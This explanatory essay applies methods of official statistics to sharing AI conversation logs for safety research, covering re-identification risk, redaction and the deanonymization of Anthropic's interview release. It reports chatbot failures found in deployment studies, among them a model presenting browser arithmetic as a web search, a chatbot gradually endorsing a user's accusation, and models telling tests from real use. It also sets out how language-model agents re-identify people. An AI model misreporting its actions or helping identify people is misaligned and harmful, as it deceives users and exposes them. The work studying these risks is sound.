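# Sharing AI Conversation Logs for Safety Research with the Methods of Official Statistics

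## Conversation logs, safety research and official statistics

AI companies store the conversations that people have with their chatbots. A conversation log is the text of one user's exchange with an AI system, along with its time stamps, the user's account data, and the name of the model that answered.

Researchers in AI alignment would like to read such logs. They study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. Much of this research relies on test questions that researchers write themselves. These questions miss failures that nobody thought of, and newer models can often tell them apart from real use. Real conversations would help with both problems. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that labs usually cannot share these conversations with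 outsiders because they are private. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who built a public collection, write in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that companies are also reluctant to share because they worry about competitors.

National statistical offices have worked on a similar problem for decades. The US Census Bureau asks every household who lives there, how old they are and how they are related. The law requires it to keep the answers confidential, but it must also publish results that legislators, economists and town planners can use. Such offices mostly publish tables of totals. They also publish microdata, which have one record per person, household or firm, because researchers cannot use totals that somebody else chose to find out, for example, whether nurses with small children leave the profession sooner.

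Before releasing microdata, an office removes direct identifiers, such as names, email addresses and account numbers. This step alone protects people poorly, because a combination of other details, such as age, occupation and district, may fit only one person in a town. Statisticians call these details quasi-identifiers. A neighbour who knows them can find the person's record and read the rest of it. Matching a record to a real person after its direct identifiers have been removed is called re-identification. To make this harder, offices also make values less precise, withhold them, alter them at random, publish artificial records, or let researchers use the real records only under supervision. Offices disagree about which of these methods to use, most sharply over the 2020 US census.

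### The pharmacist

An invented case shows why a conversation is harder to protect than a census form. A pharmacist with twins works the night shift in a town of 9,000 people. Over several weeks she tells a chatbot that a colleague is tampering with the stock. At first the chatbot suggests miscounts and delivery errors as explanations. She then reports that the counts are off only after his shifts, that a seal looked odd, and that he has swapped nights with someone. By the third week the chatbot agrees with her and is drafting a list of the evidence against him.

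Her name appears nowhere in the text, so deleting names would not protect her. The town might have a dozen pharmacists, of whom two work nights and one has twins, so many people there could identify her. They could then identify the colleague, who never used the chatbot but is accused of a crime in the log.

The details that identify the pharmacist are largely the ones a researcher needs to understand the failure. If an editor cut her job, shift, twins and town, a researcher would struggle to say what went wrong, or whether anything did. As a pharmacist she can count stock, so her suspicion may be sound. Night work and twins leave her short of sleep, and she had told the chatbot about both. In a small town her manager may be the colleague's friend, which bears on whether "talk to your manager" was good advice.

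### Risk against utility

In 2001, George Duncan, Sallie Keller-McNulty and Lynne Stokes introduced the risk-utility map, a graph of this conflict. The horizontal axis shows utility, which is how well released data still serve the research they were released for. The vertical axis shows disclosure risk, which is the risk that someone learns from released data who a record belongs to or something confidential about a person. Every possible release is a point on the map, with the untouched records at the top right and publishing nothing at the bottom left. A method with an adjustable setting traces a curve between the two. For example, an office can publish ages in single years, five-year bands or ten-year bands, and each step toward wider bands moves the point down and to the left.

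The office then draws a horizontal line at the highest risk it will accept and chooses the point furthest to the right that is on or below the line. In symbols, it chooses the release *r* that maximises *U*(*r*) subject to *R*(*r*) ≤ *R*max. The office can also use the map to rank methods, because a method whose curve runs below another's gives the same utility at less risk.

Measuring risk and utility, the map's two axes, is the hard part. Risk depends on what an intruder (anyone who tries to re-identify people in released data) already knows, and statisticians have several competing measures of it. Utility depends on the research question. Suppose a lab changes "night-shift pharmacist" to "health worker" in a conversation log. Researchers counting how often chatbots endorse accusations against colleagues would lose almost nothing, but researchers studying why this chatbot did so would lose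 most of the detail they need. Because the same release can have high utility for one study and low utility for another, labs need to distinguish between uses before they distinguish between methods.

### Six uses of a log

Replay is the use with the most detailed published evidence. Researchers give real conversations to a new model and see how it answers. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a large-scale version under the name Deployment Simulation. The full account is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It works like this:

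1. From recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, the researchers pick user messages at random. They keep everything up to and including the chosen message and delete what came after.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. For each known kind, an AI grader with a fixed prompt counts how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
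5. After release, the same graders run on real traffic, and the researchers compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

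The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. Among categories of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, a set of prompts on which earlier models had failed, was right in 7 of 13. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay where it was for the previous model. They found no overall gain for GPT-5.4, although the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed most. The GPT-5.4 forecasts also incorporated a software change made after that model's release, though the team fixed the forecasts before looking at the held-out results. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses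 its browser as a calculator and presents this as a web search. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

The forecasts are useful but sometimes badly wrong. The large errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and the live software, and much less from the conversations. Using real text also made the simulations harder to recognise as tests than invented text had. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of the real ones and at least 98.9 percent of every traditional test set.

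Replay requires the whole conversation, more or less as the user wrote it, but not the user's identity. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, looked for stated requirements such as a budget, a place or a correction in 670 commercial conversations. In 50.3 percent of them, at least one requirement appeared earlier and was missing from the final message. Tannenbaum did not measure how much the missing history changes a model's answers, but Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did in *DelusionEval*, using conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent after the researchers added another 350 earlier messages. The researchers did not release these long extracts because they judged that they could not reliably de-identify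 them. In the pharmacist's case, a careful lab would likewise cut the weeks of history that changed the chatbot's answer.

Estimating how often a failure occurs requires a large, recent, random sample. If a failure occurs with probability *p* per conversation, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 100,000 conversations, a researcher can expect to catch failures that occur in as few as about 0.003 percent of conversations, the figure that Sheahan and Carroll give. A grader must read the text to count failures, but only a rate per category needs to be released. Of the six uses, this one requires the least disclosure.

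Finding unknown failures by reading conversations is the use that suffers most from editing, because nobody can say in advance which details a reader will need. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, and then diagnose what the chatbot had done. The chatbot was roughly twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour in these conversations. One user had felt a strong earthquake, and the chatbot insisted on a different one somewhere else. Another asked for a spreadsheet macro and got one that deleted whole rows, which came to light only when the user ran it and complained. A reader could not find the first failure if the place had been removed, or the second if the later messages had been.

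A fourth use is to train and test classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "harassment" or "self-harm". Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model on up to 1,000 flagged messages in each of five categories. On a hard set of 110 hand-picked messages, the model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.71 scored by the much larger GPT-4. Classifiers need many real examples, including the most disturbing ones, with labels that people can check. The examples need not come from a representative sample or be linked by author. A lab could therefore release single messages with little context, which would considerably reduce the risk of disclosure. Such messages would not help anyone build a detector for the slow drift in the pharmacist's case.

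Outsiders also want to check the figures labs publish. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9 percent of conversations with its model Claude are for emotional support, advice or companionship, and OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of mental health crises. Both companies used AI graders. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, urge caution about such figures. Their own grader flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers read every one and confirmed only 82. The raw count was therefore about 60 percent too high, before allowing for any messages the grader missed. To check a lab's figure in this way, an outsider needs the lab's definitions and grader prompts, and has to read a random sample of the conversations. A few hundred might be enough, and the outsider would not need to take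 copies away.

The last use is to follow one user over weeks. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tracked about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through six months of 2024. By linking each user's conversations, they found that individuals barely changed. Users as a group moved towards longer messages and harder tasks because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. Unlinked conversations could not have distinguished this from people learning. The study used coarse labels such as topic and type of task, and averaged results over more than 200 users at a time, so linking conversations did not require publishing any text.

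The pharmacist's case requires both the links and the words. Moore and colleagues had both for 19 people who reported psychological harm, in logs totalling 391,562 messages. They found that when either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long afterwards. Users and family members volunteered the logs, several through a support group. Logs from 19 people recruited this way can show what a spiral looks like but not how common it is.

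### The public collections

Researchers without access to a lab's logs have mostly relied on two public collections, both now dated. Zheng and colleagues gathered one of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M, between April and August 2023 from a free website where visitors could compare chatbots. It holds one million conversations with 25 models. Visitors agreed to publication by accepting the terms of use. The team said it made its best efforts to remove conversations containing personal information, and it kept unsafe material so that others could study it. Researchers still use the collection. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) analyses its 777,453 English conversations, but warns that many visitors came to probe and compare models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how users' habits form, uses the other collection, WildChat, because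 LMSYS-Chat-1M holds little information about users.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 to anyone who clicked through two consent screens, and published 1,039,785 conversations as *WildChat*. They used software to find and remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links in ten or more languages. They kept each user's country and state, some browser details, and a hash of the IP address, a scrambled code that stays the same as long as the address does. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew its 100,000 transcripts from this release.

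A newer version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it had a large share of expert users and, in its later months, of automated requests built from templates, so they excluded everything from September 2024 on. The dataset is also poorly suited to following people over time. After they removed addresses that several people probably shared, 2.5 million conversations came from 1.8 million hashed addresses, an average of fewer than 1.5 each.

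WildChat substitutes for private logs better than its age suggests. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations and got forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. It fails where the way people use AI has changed. Sheahan and Carroll measured errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour tied to tools and longer tasks than for the other kinds. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, so a case like the pharmacist's would hardly ever appear.

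### The AOL release

Zhao and colleagues wrote that their precautions made it infeasible to trace any conversation to an individual. They also conceded that the hashed addresses and browser details might let someone link one user's conversations together. An episode from 2006 suggests that this risk deserves more weight than their assurance.

In August of that year AOL, then a large American internet provider, posted about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users for academics to study. The company had replaced each user name with a number, but that number still linked all of the person's queries over three months. Within days Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of the *New York Times* traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in one subdivision of her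 county. AOL withdrew the file and apologised, and its chief technology officer resigned, but the company could not retrieve the copies that had already spread across the web.

No single one of those searches would have identified her. The reporters needed the whole list and a telephone directory. The pharmacist's log would have made their job easier, because people explain themselves to a chatbot in full sentences, and the time stamps alone would show that the pharmacist was awake and at work at four in the morning.

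## Disclosure and how its risk is measured

The reporters who traced user 4417749 learned first that the searches were Thelma Arnold's and then, from the rest of the list, what she had been looking up. Statisticians call the first identity disclosure, or re-identification. They call the second attribute disclosure, which means learning something confidential about the person as a result. Duncan and Lambert separated the two in *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata* in the 1980s, when statisticians were using one word for both. They also described inferential disclosure, in which someone uses released data to make a better guess about a person without finding that person's record.

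All of these could happen to the pharmacist. Suppose a lab publishes her log without her name. Her manager reads about the night shift and the twins and recognises her, which is identity disclosure. He then reads that she suspects a colleague and is short of sleep, which is attribute disclosure. If the lab instead leaves her log out and publishes only a finding from thousands of others that most night-shift workers who confide in a chatbot sleep badly, there is still a risk of inferential disclosure, because the manager knows that she works nights and uses a chatbot and guesses that she sleeps badly too.

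### General truths

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a definition broad enough to cover every case above. Shlomo (2021), in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*, quotes his requirement that a released statistic reveal nothing about an individual that people could not learn without it.

Taken literally, this would rule out most useful research. When studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, anyone who knew a smoker could make a better guess about that person's health, even if the smoker had not been in a study. Deleting one participant's record would not have prevented this inference about them, because the other records would have shown the same link. The only way to prevent it would have been to abandon the research, which smokers stood to gain the most from.

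Statistical offices therefore do not normally count such a finding as a breach. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *What types of disclosures can take place and be managed*, disclosure control is meant to prevent identity and attribute disclosure, but not inferential disclosure. This helps safety researchers, who mostly want to learn about general patterns, such as how often chatbots endorse accusations against colleagues.

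Some inferences still matter. The UK Information Commissioner's guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, gives the example of someone who sees that a house sold for £500,000 and estimates the owner's income at about £100,000. The regulator treats that estimate as the owner's personal data, even if it is wrong. A finding about very few people is also hardly general. If a lab reported that every night-shift pharmacist in one small town distrusted a colleague, readers could apply the finding to each pharmacist. Statistics Iceland counts such a finding as attribute disclosure because people can identify the group's members.

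Duncan and Lambert also mention a general truth that the data holder may want to hide. The US tax authority keeps its tax compliance model secret, and an outsider with enough tax records might be able to rebuild it. AI companies have a similar concern, because a competitor could use their conversations to train an imitation of their model even if the users' identities were hidden.

### Groups of look-alikes

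To measure the risk of identity disclosure, statisticians first ask what an intruder is likely to know. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for microdata produced from social survey data* (2026) lists age, sex, marital status, occupation, household composition and place of residence among the quasi-identifiers. Statisticians call a combination of such values a key, and the pharmacist's key is her job, shift, twins and town.

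If *F* people in the population share a key, an intruder with a list of the whole population can only pick one of them at random, so the chance of a correct match is 1/*F*. Several risk measures in sdcTools' *Microdata*, a chapter of a handbook for European statistical offices, estimate this fraction.

An office seldom knows *F*, but it can count the records in its own file that share a key. A file is *k*-anonymous if every record shares its key with at least *k* − 1 others. Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced this rule in 1998. The usual values of *k* are 3 and 5, according to the Government Analysis Function. An office merges categories or drops columns until every group has at least *k* records.

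This can destroy a lot of information. NHS Digital, which managed data for England's health service, wanted to share a survey of about 120,000 15-year-olds that included questions on smoking, drugs and bullying. Its staff found that many combinations of area, ethnic group, religion, family composition and similar details applied to fewer than five children. They could not merge the areas, because the survey existed to produce local results. They kept only four identifying columns: local authority, sex, ethnic group (in five broad categories) and deprivation (in three levels). They also swapped a random quarter of the remaining rare cases between areas. The same treatment would remove the mention of twins from the pharmacist's log, and probably the mention of her job.

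Even a *k*-anonymous file can reveal confidential information about someone. Suppose a lab coarsens details until five logs share the key "health worker, nights, northern region", and all five users accuse a colleague of theft. A manager who knows that his employee wrote one of the five logs can't tell which, but he still learns that the employee accused a colleague of theft. In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed *l*-diversity to prevent this. Under their rule, each group must also contain at least *l* well-represented values of the confidential attribute. With *l* = 3, the five users would need to have made at least three different complaints. However, simply counting values doesn't account for their meaning, so theft, fraud and tampering would count as three. The lab must also decide in advance which attribute is confidential, but any sentence in a conversation could contain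 confidential information.

### Unique in the file or unique in the town

A record is a sample unique if no other record in the released file has the same key, and a population unique if nobody else in the population has it. Many sample uniques are fairly safe because plenty of people outside the file share their key, but *k*-anonymity treats every sample unique as a problem.

We can use invented shares to work out which kind the pharmacist is. Of the town's 9,000 residents, 1 in 1,000 is a pharmacist, and 3 of those 9 pharmacists work nights. One person in 60 has twins, so the expected number of night-shift pharmacists with twins is 3/60, or 0.05. Her log shows that there is at least one, and an intruder wants to know whether there is a second.

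Shlomo describes a way to estimate this that was developed by Chris Skinner, a British statistician. It treats the number of people with a given key as a Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of rare events, with mean *λ*. The share of the population in the released file is *π*. If the file has exactly one record with that key, the number of look-alikes outside the file is also Poisson, with mean *μ* = *λ*(1 − *π*). The chance that there are no look-alikes outside the file is e^(−*μ*). The average chance of a correct match, allowing for possible look-alikes, is (1 − e^(−*μ*))/*μ*. When the file covers only a tiny share of the town, *μ* is almost equal to *λ*, and the results are as follows.

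| What the intruder knows | Expected number (*λ*) | Chance that she is the only one | Chance of a correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 9 | 0.01% | 11% |
| Pharmacist, works nights | 3 | 5% | 32% |
| Pharmacist, works nights, has twins | 0.05 | 95% | 98% |

Someone who matches all three details is almost certainly her. If the lab deleted only the mention of the twins, the intruder's chance of being right would fall to 32 percent, but researchers would lose one of the reasons she was short of sleep.

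Multiplying the shares assumes that the details are independent, so that night-shift pharmacists are as likely as anyone else to have twins. But parents of small children might choose nights so that one of them is always at home. If that doubled the share with twins, the expected number would be 0.1, and a match would still be correct 95 percent of the time. The assumption fails badly when one detail implies another. Pharmacists have pharmacy degrees, so learning that a pharmacist has one does not narrow the search.

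A 32 percent chance may be enough for some intruders. In Duncan and Lambert's model, an intruder names someone only if (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *q* × *M*. Here *p* is the chance that the best match is right, *q* is the chance that the person is in the file, *W* is the intruder's loss from naming the wrong person, and *M* is the loss from missing the right one. A manager who could face a tribunal for punishing the wrong employee has a high *W* and needs to be fairly sure, while somebody who wants to embarrass the lab has a low *W* and will name a person even when the match is probably wrong. The Government Analysis Function warns that wrong matches can seriously harm the people named, who in this case would be the other night-shift pharmacists.

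*q* depends on whether the intruder knows who is in the file, which statisticians call response knowledge. Releasing a small random sample protects people from strangers, who cannot tell whether a given person is in it. It gives much less protection against a friend who already knows that the pharmacist's log was released.

### Many small details

Groups of records that match on the key shrink quickly as an office adds columns to it. A survey of smoking, drinking and drug use among English pupils had about 6,000 records. With region, sex, age, ethnic group and free school meals as the key, 942 records were in groups of fewer than five. Adding household size raised the number to 2,663. Adding a code for each school, without the school's name, put all but 50 records in such groups. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) suggested leaving the code out. A code that links one user's conversations,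 such as the hashed addresses in WildChat, has the same kind of effect.

Three columns of data can be enough to identify someone. Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87 percent of Americans had a combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth that no one else shared. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) still uses this figure to introduce the subject. The pharmacist's town shows why the figure is so high. Two sexes, 365 birthdays and about 80 years of birth make 58,400 combinations, for only 9,000 residents. On average, a resident shares a combination with 0.15 others, so the chance of sharing it with no one is about e^(−0.15), or 86 percent. Philippe Golle repeated Sweeney's calculation in 2006 and got 63 percent.

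A statistical office can coarsen three columns, but Netflix's data had thousands. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 500,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names and, according to *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013), deleted some ratings, inserted others and changed some dates.

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then compared the file with public reviews on the film website IMDb. Their program scored every Netflix record by how closely its ratings and dates agreed with those of one IMDb user. It gave more weight to films that few people had rated, and accepted the best match only if its score was well above the second best. They found matches for two of a few dozen IMDb users, and the ratings these two had given only on Netflix hinted at their politics. They also calculated that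 an intruder who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings could single out that person's record for 99 percent of subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks.

*K*-anonymity offers little protection against this attack. Most subscribers had rated only a small fraction of the films, so hardly any two records were alike, and any film could serve as a quasi-identifier. Even 33 independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population, have more possible combinations than there are people on Earth. Netflix would have had to delete nearly everything to make each record match four others. The small changes it made to the data didn't prevent the attack, because the program could identify a record when only most of the details agreed.

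### Why text is harder

A long conversation contains as many scattered details as a Netflix record, but they aren't sorted into columns. A statistical office that wants to replace ages with age bands knows which column to change. In a chat log, the pharmacist might mention her twins' age in a question about car seats and her town in a complaint about the only bridge being closed.

Readers can also work out facts that the user never states. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used an AI model to write 822 interviews from public information about real people, then checked which personal details the text revealed. The interviews stated 30.8 percent of the details outright and implied another 21.6 percent, so about two in five of the details a reader could recover were only implied. That share may be lower in real conversations, because Wen and Li told the model to hint at names and other direct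 identifiers. Slightly over half of the recoverable details came after the first of the eight exchanges, so editing only the introductions would miss many of them.

Writing style can identify a person even when the facts in a text do not. Lermen and colleagues treat never capitalising sentences as a personal detail, like living in Texas, and they found that language models can now collect and match such details cheaply. Someone who reads the pharmacist's emails every day may recognise her from her phrasing alone.

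The log also describes other people, which makes the pharmacist easier to identify. Household surveys have a mild form of this problem, because the combination of everyone's age and sex is unique for most households above a fairly modest size. An intruder could identify the pharmacist through her twins, her manager or the colleague she accuses. For example, someone who recognises the colleague from his swapped shifts can work out who is complaining about him.

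Statistical offices mostly avoid the problem by not publishing text. For Taking Part, a survey about culture and sport in England, the Government Analysis Function advises omitting free-text answers or coding them into broad categories, because respondents can write anything.

### Intruder tests

A data holder who cannot list the quasi-identifiers can still measure risk by attacking the data. In the 1980s the statistician Spruill proposed an early way to do this without human intruders. Each altered record is compared with all the originals to find the share of altered records whose closest original is their true source. The risk is that share multiplied by the fraction of records released.

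British statistical offices began using human intruders to test disclosure risk partly because of a court case. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, asked the Department of Health for detailed abortion statistics, and the department withheld counts below ten. The High Court ruled in 2011 that the figures were not personal data. According to Tudor and colleagues, a key reason was that the department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify the women. In 2012 the Information Commissioner recommended a "motivated intruder" test.

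The ICO describes this intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder can use the internet, libraries, public records and AI chatbots, and may question people who know the target. Possible intruders include journalists, stalkers, estranged partners and researchers who want to prove a point. The data holder can run the test with its own staff, hired outsiders, or both. A lucky guess does not count as disclosure, because the intruder needs some certainty that the data are about one person and not another.

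The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) describes a test in which several volunteers sign a confidentiality declaration and get a fixed amount of time with the data and relevant internet sources. If they correctly identify people and learn something new about them, the data need more protection. British assessors now have to consider intruders who are specialists with specialist tools, whereas twenty years ago they imagined a government analyst with ordinary office software and a few hours to spare.

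ONS ran a large test of this kind before publishing tables from the 2011 census. To protect the tables, it had swapped a small share of households with similar households elsewhere, so a count of one in a table might refer to somebody from another area. Because the data were still secret, the 18 intruders all came from within ONS, and one of them was an outside contractor. Only two had significant experience of disclosure control. Each received:

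- a selection of 89 tables for an area they chose, mostly their own, including tables for neighbourhoods with as few as 100 people
- one laptop with the tables and another with internet access
- a guide to finding people online and up to £50 for paid websites
- a 20-minute briefing and about three and a half hours to search.

For each person they thought they had found, the intruders wrote down the name and address, the relevant table cell, and how confident they were. To score a claim, ONS traced the cell back to the original census form and checked whether the name and address matched. A claim about someone whose record ONS had swapped out of the area therefore counted as wrong, even if the cell happened to describe that person correctly.

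The intruders made just over 50 claims, and about 45 percent were correct. Claims about themselves or their families were right 61 percent of the time, and claims about neighbours 36 percent. Intruders who were 60 to 79 percent sure were right 67 percent of the time, but those who were at least 80 percent sure were right only 47 percent of the time. Some could not find themselves because they had forgotten what they wrote on the form. Only one claim started from public information about a stranger, and it was wrong. In a tiny number of cases, an intruder inferred something new about the person, and not all of those inferences were correct.

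ONS had wanted "sufficient uncertainty", which Tudor and colleagues took to mean, at a minimum, that most claims should be wrong. The tables met that standard, but the result offers limited reassurance because the intruders had half a day, worked for ONS and saw only some of the tables. In an earlier test on Ministry of Justice reoffending records, student intruders matched a record to an offender named on a local news website, and the ministry made the data less detailed before releasing them.

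A lab could not expect intruders to be wrong as often with conversation logs as they were with the census. The census intruders were often wrong because a table cell holds only a few facts, and swapping made even those unreliable. In an unaltered log, each further page helps the reader confirm or reject a first guess. The ONS results also suggest that the main risk comes from people who already know the user, whom a test with only strangers would miss. A lab could instead ask some users for permission to show their edited logs to a few of their colleagues or relatives, mixed in with strangers' logs, and count how often those readers pick the right one.

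## Redaction and coarsening of text

The simplest way to make those readers guess wrong is to give them less information. Statistical offices do this by withholding values (suppression) or publishing them in less detail (coarsening). Neither method adds anything false, so researchers can trust the data that remain.

### Rounding, ranges and hidden cells

Mather's *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* describes the usual forms of coarsening as rounding values, merging small areas into larger ones, and reporting ranges instead of exact counts. Offices that publish microdata also use top-coding, which replaces every value above a limit with the limit itself. A file might show all incomes over £150,000 as "£150,000 or more", so that nobody can identify the only millionaire in a village. Economists can still study typical incomes, but they learn little about the rich. US agencies have used coarsening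 for decades, generally with other methods, and a government order of June 2026 made it the preferred method at the Census Bureau.

In microdata, suppression can mean removing a single value. A statistical office might delete the occupation of the only judge in a district and keep everyone else's. Tables need more care because they include totals. Suppose a health authority counts the pharmacists who reported missing stock last year and hides any count below three. If only one count is hidden, a reader can find it by subtracting the others from the total.

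| | Day shift | Night shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Town B | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Town C | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 34 | 15 | 49 |

Hiding only the 1 doesn't protect it, because anyone can subtract 14 from 15. If the authority hides the 14 as well, a reader can still get the 1 from the night-shift column, since 15 − 6 − 8 = 1. The authority must also hide another number in that column, say Town B's 6, and then Town B's 11, because 17 − 11 would reveal the 6. With all four hidden, a reader can work out only that Towns A and B had 7 night-shift reports between them, so Town A's count could be anything from 0 to 7. Statisticians use the term secondary suppression for hiding harmless numbers, here three of them, to protect another.

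Removing a detail from a conversation may not hide it, because people repeat themselves, and the repetition can reveal the detail much as a table's totals can reveal a suppressed number. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and that they are now 25. If an editor removes only one of these statements, a reader can still learn the person's age from the other. The authority could use arithmetic to find every way to recover its hidden number, but an editor has to think of everything a reader might infer.

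### The pharmacist's message, edited four ways

Suppose the pharmacist types this during her second week: "Did the count again at 4, two boxes short, and it's only ever after Dan's shifts. Seal looked odd too. Twins were up all day so I'm running on maybe two hours." A lab could edit the message in any of these ways before publishing it.

| Edit | What a researcher would read |
|---|---|
| Mask names | Did the count again at 4, two boxes short, and it's only ever after [NAME]'s shifts. Seal looked odd too. Twins were up all day so I'm running on maybe two hours. |
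| Generalise details | Did the count again in the night, some stock missing, and it's only ever after one colleague's shifts. Packaging looked odd too. The kids were up all day so I've hardly slept. |
| Cut passages | Did the count again at 4, two boxes short. [CUT] Seal looked odd too. [CUT] |
| Paraphrase | I recounted the stock overnight and found a shortage, which only happens after a particular colleague has worked. The packaging also seemed unusual. My children kept me awake, so I am very tired. |

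Masking costs the researcher nothing here. It makes Dan harder for strangers to find but does nothing for the pharmacist.

Generalising is the counterpart of coarsening, and it protects her better. But a researcher who reads "some stock" can no longer judge whether her suspicion was reasonable, because two boxes might be an ordinary counting error and twenty would not be. The editor would also have to rewrite any chatbot reply that repeated the detail, such as "two boxes in one night is a lot to lose", and the researcher would then be studying words that the model never wrote.

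Cutting the message removes the accusation and the lack of sleep, which make the conversation interesting for safety research. Replaying the shortened message to a new model would only test how it handles a stock count.

A paraphrase keeps most of the facts and hides the clipped style that a colleague might recognise, but it loses the wording, which some studies depend on. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) labelled all 17,930 turns of conversation from two trials of a career-advice chatbot, recording how certain participants sounded in each message they wrote. They also counted how often the chatbot pressed people to decide, and found that the people it pressed most had the most doubt about their careers at the end. An editor who changed "I guess I'll apply" to "I plan to apply" would have damaged the measurement of certainty. Paraphrasing would cause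 the same problem for research on the pharmacist, since her growing certainty over three weeks is part of what went wrong.

Researchers would therefore choose masking, and WildChat used it. The weakness of masking became easier to measure after Anthropic published a large set of redacted interviews.

### Anthropic's interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews in which an AI system asked people how they use AI at work. A thousand came from the general workforce, 125 from scientists and 125 from people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted some details, including names and the titles of publications. The interviews raise privacy concerns similar to those of conversation logs because people wrote freely, follow-up questions drew out more detail, and some people criticised their colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills.

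Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried within weeks to identify the scientists from their interviews. A language model first picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. A second model with web search then looked for the publications and rated its confidence in each match. It reported very high confidence in seven, and Li accepted six after comparing the interviews with the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

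Finding the publication does not always identify the interviewee. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates, although an interviewee who describes running the experiments probably rules some of them out. Some of the six works were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee.

When Li reported the results, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants in the general workforce may have understood this differently, because the interviewer had told them that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

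Two other teams tried to identify people from the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues ran a search agent on 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It named 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The team rejected two of the names because details in the transcripts contradicted them, which left nine. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, identified six. Nobody can say how many people were identified by more than one team, since all three teams rightly kept the names secret.

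Wen and Li then searched all 1,250 interviews. Their first pass gave a confident answer for 124, but 60 of those pointed to Anthropic's dataset and three to a business, leaving 61 that named a person. Because web search results vary between attempts, Wen and Li repeated each search up to four times. They kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times, at least twice with high confidence. After this and some further checks, they had 43 matches, or 3.4 percent of the interviews. Scientists were easier to match than other workers.

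None of these counts is certain, because no one has a list of who the interviewees were. Repeating a search removes accidental errors, but not mistakes the model makes every time. The true number could also be higher than 43, and it may grow because, as Li points out, some interviewees described papers that were still under review, which will be easy to find once published.

### Interviews with known answers

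To measure accuracy properly, Wen and Li needed interviews with people whose identities they knew. They used 822 artificial interviews, each based on someone who had answered questions about themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to their own web pages. The questions followed those in Anthropic's interviews, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. When 30 volunteers tried to tell real interviews from artificial ones, they were right 49.3 percent of the time, no better than chance.

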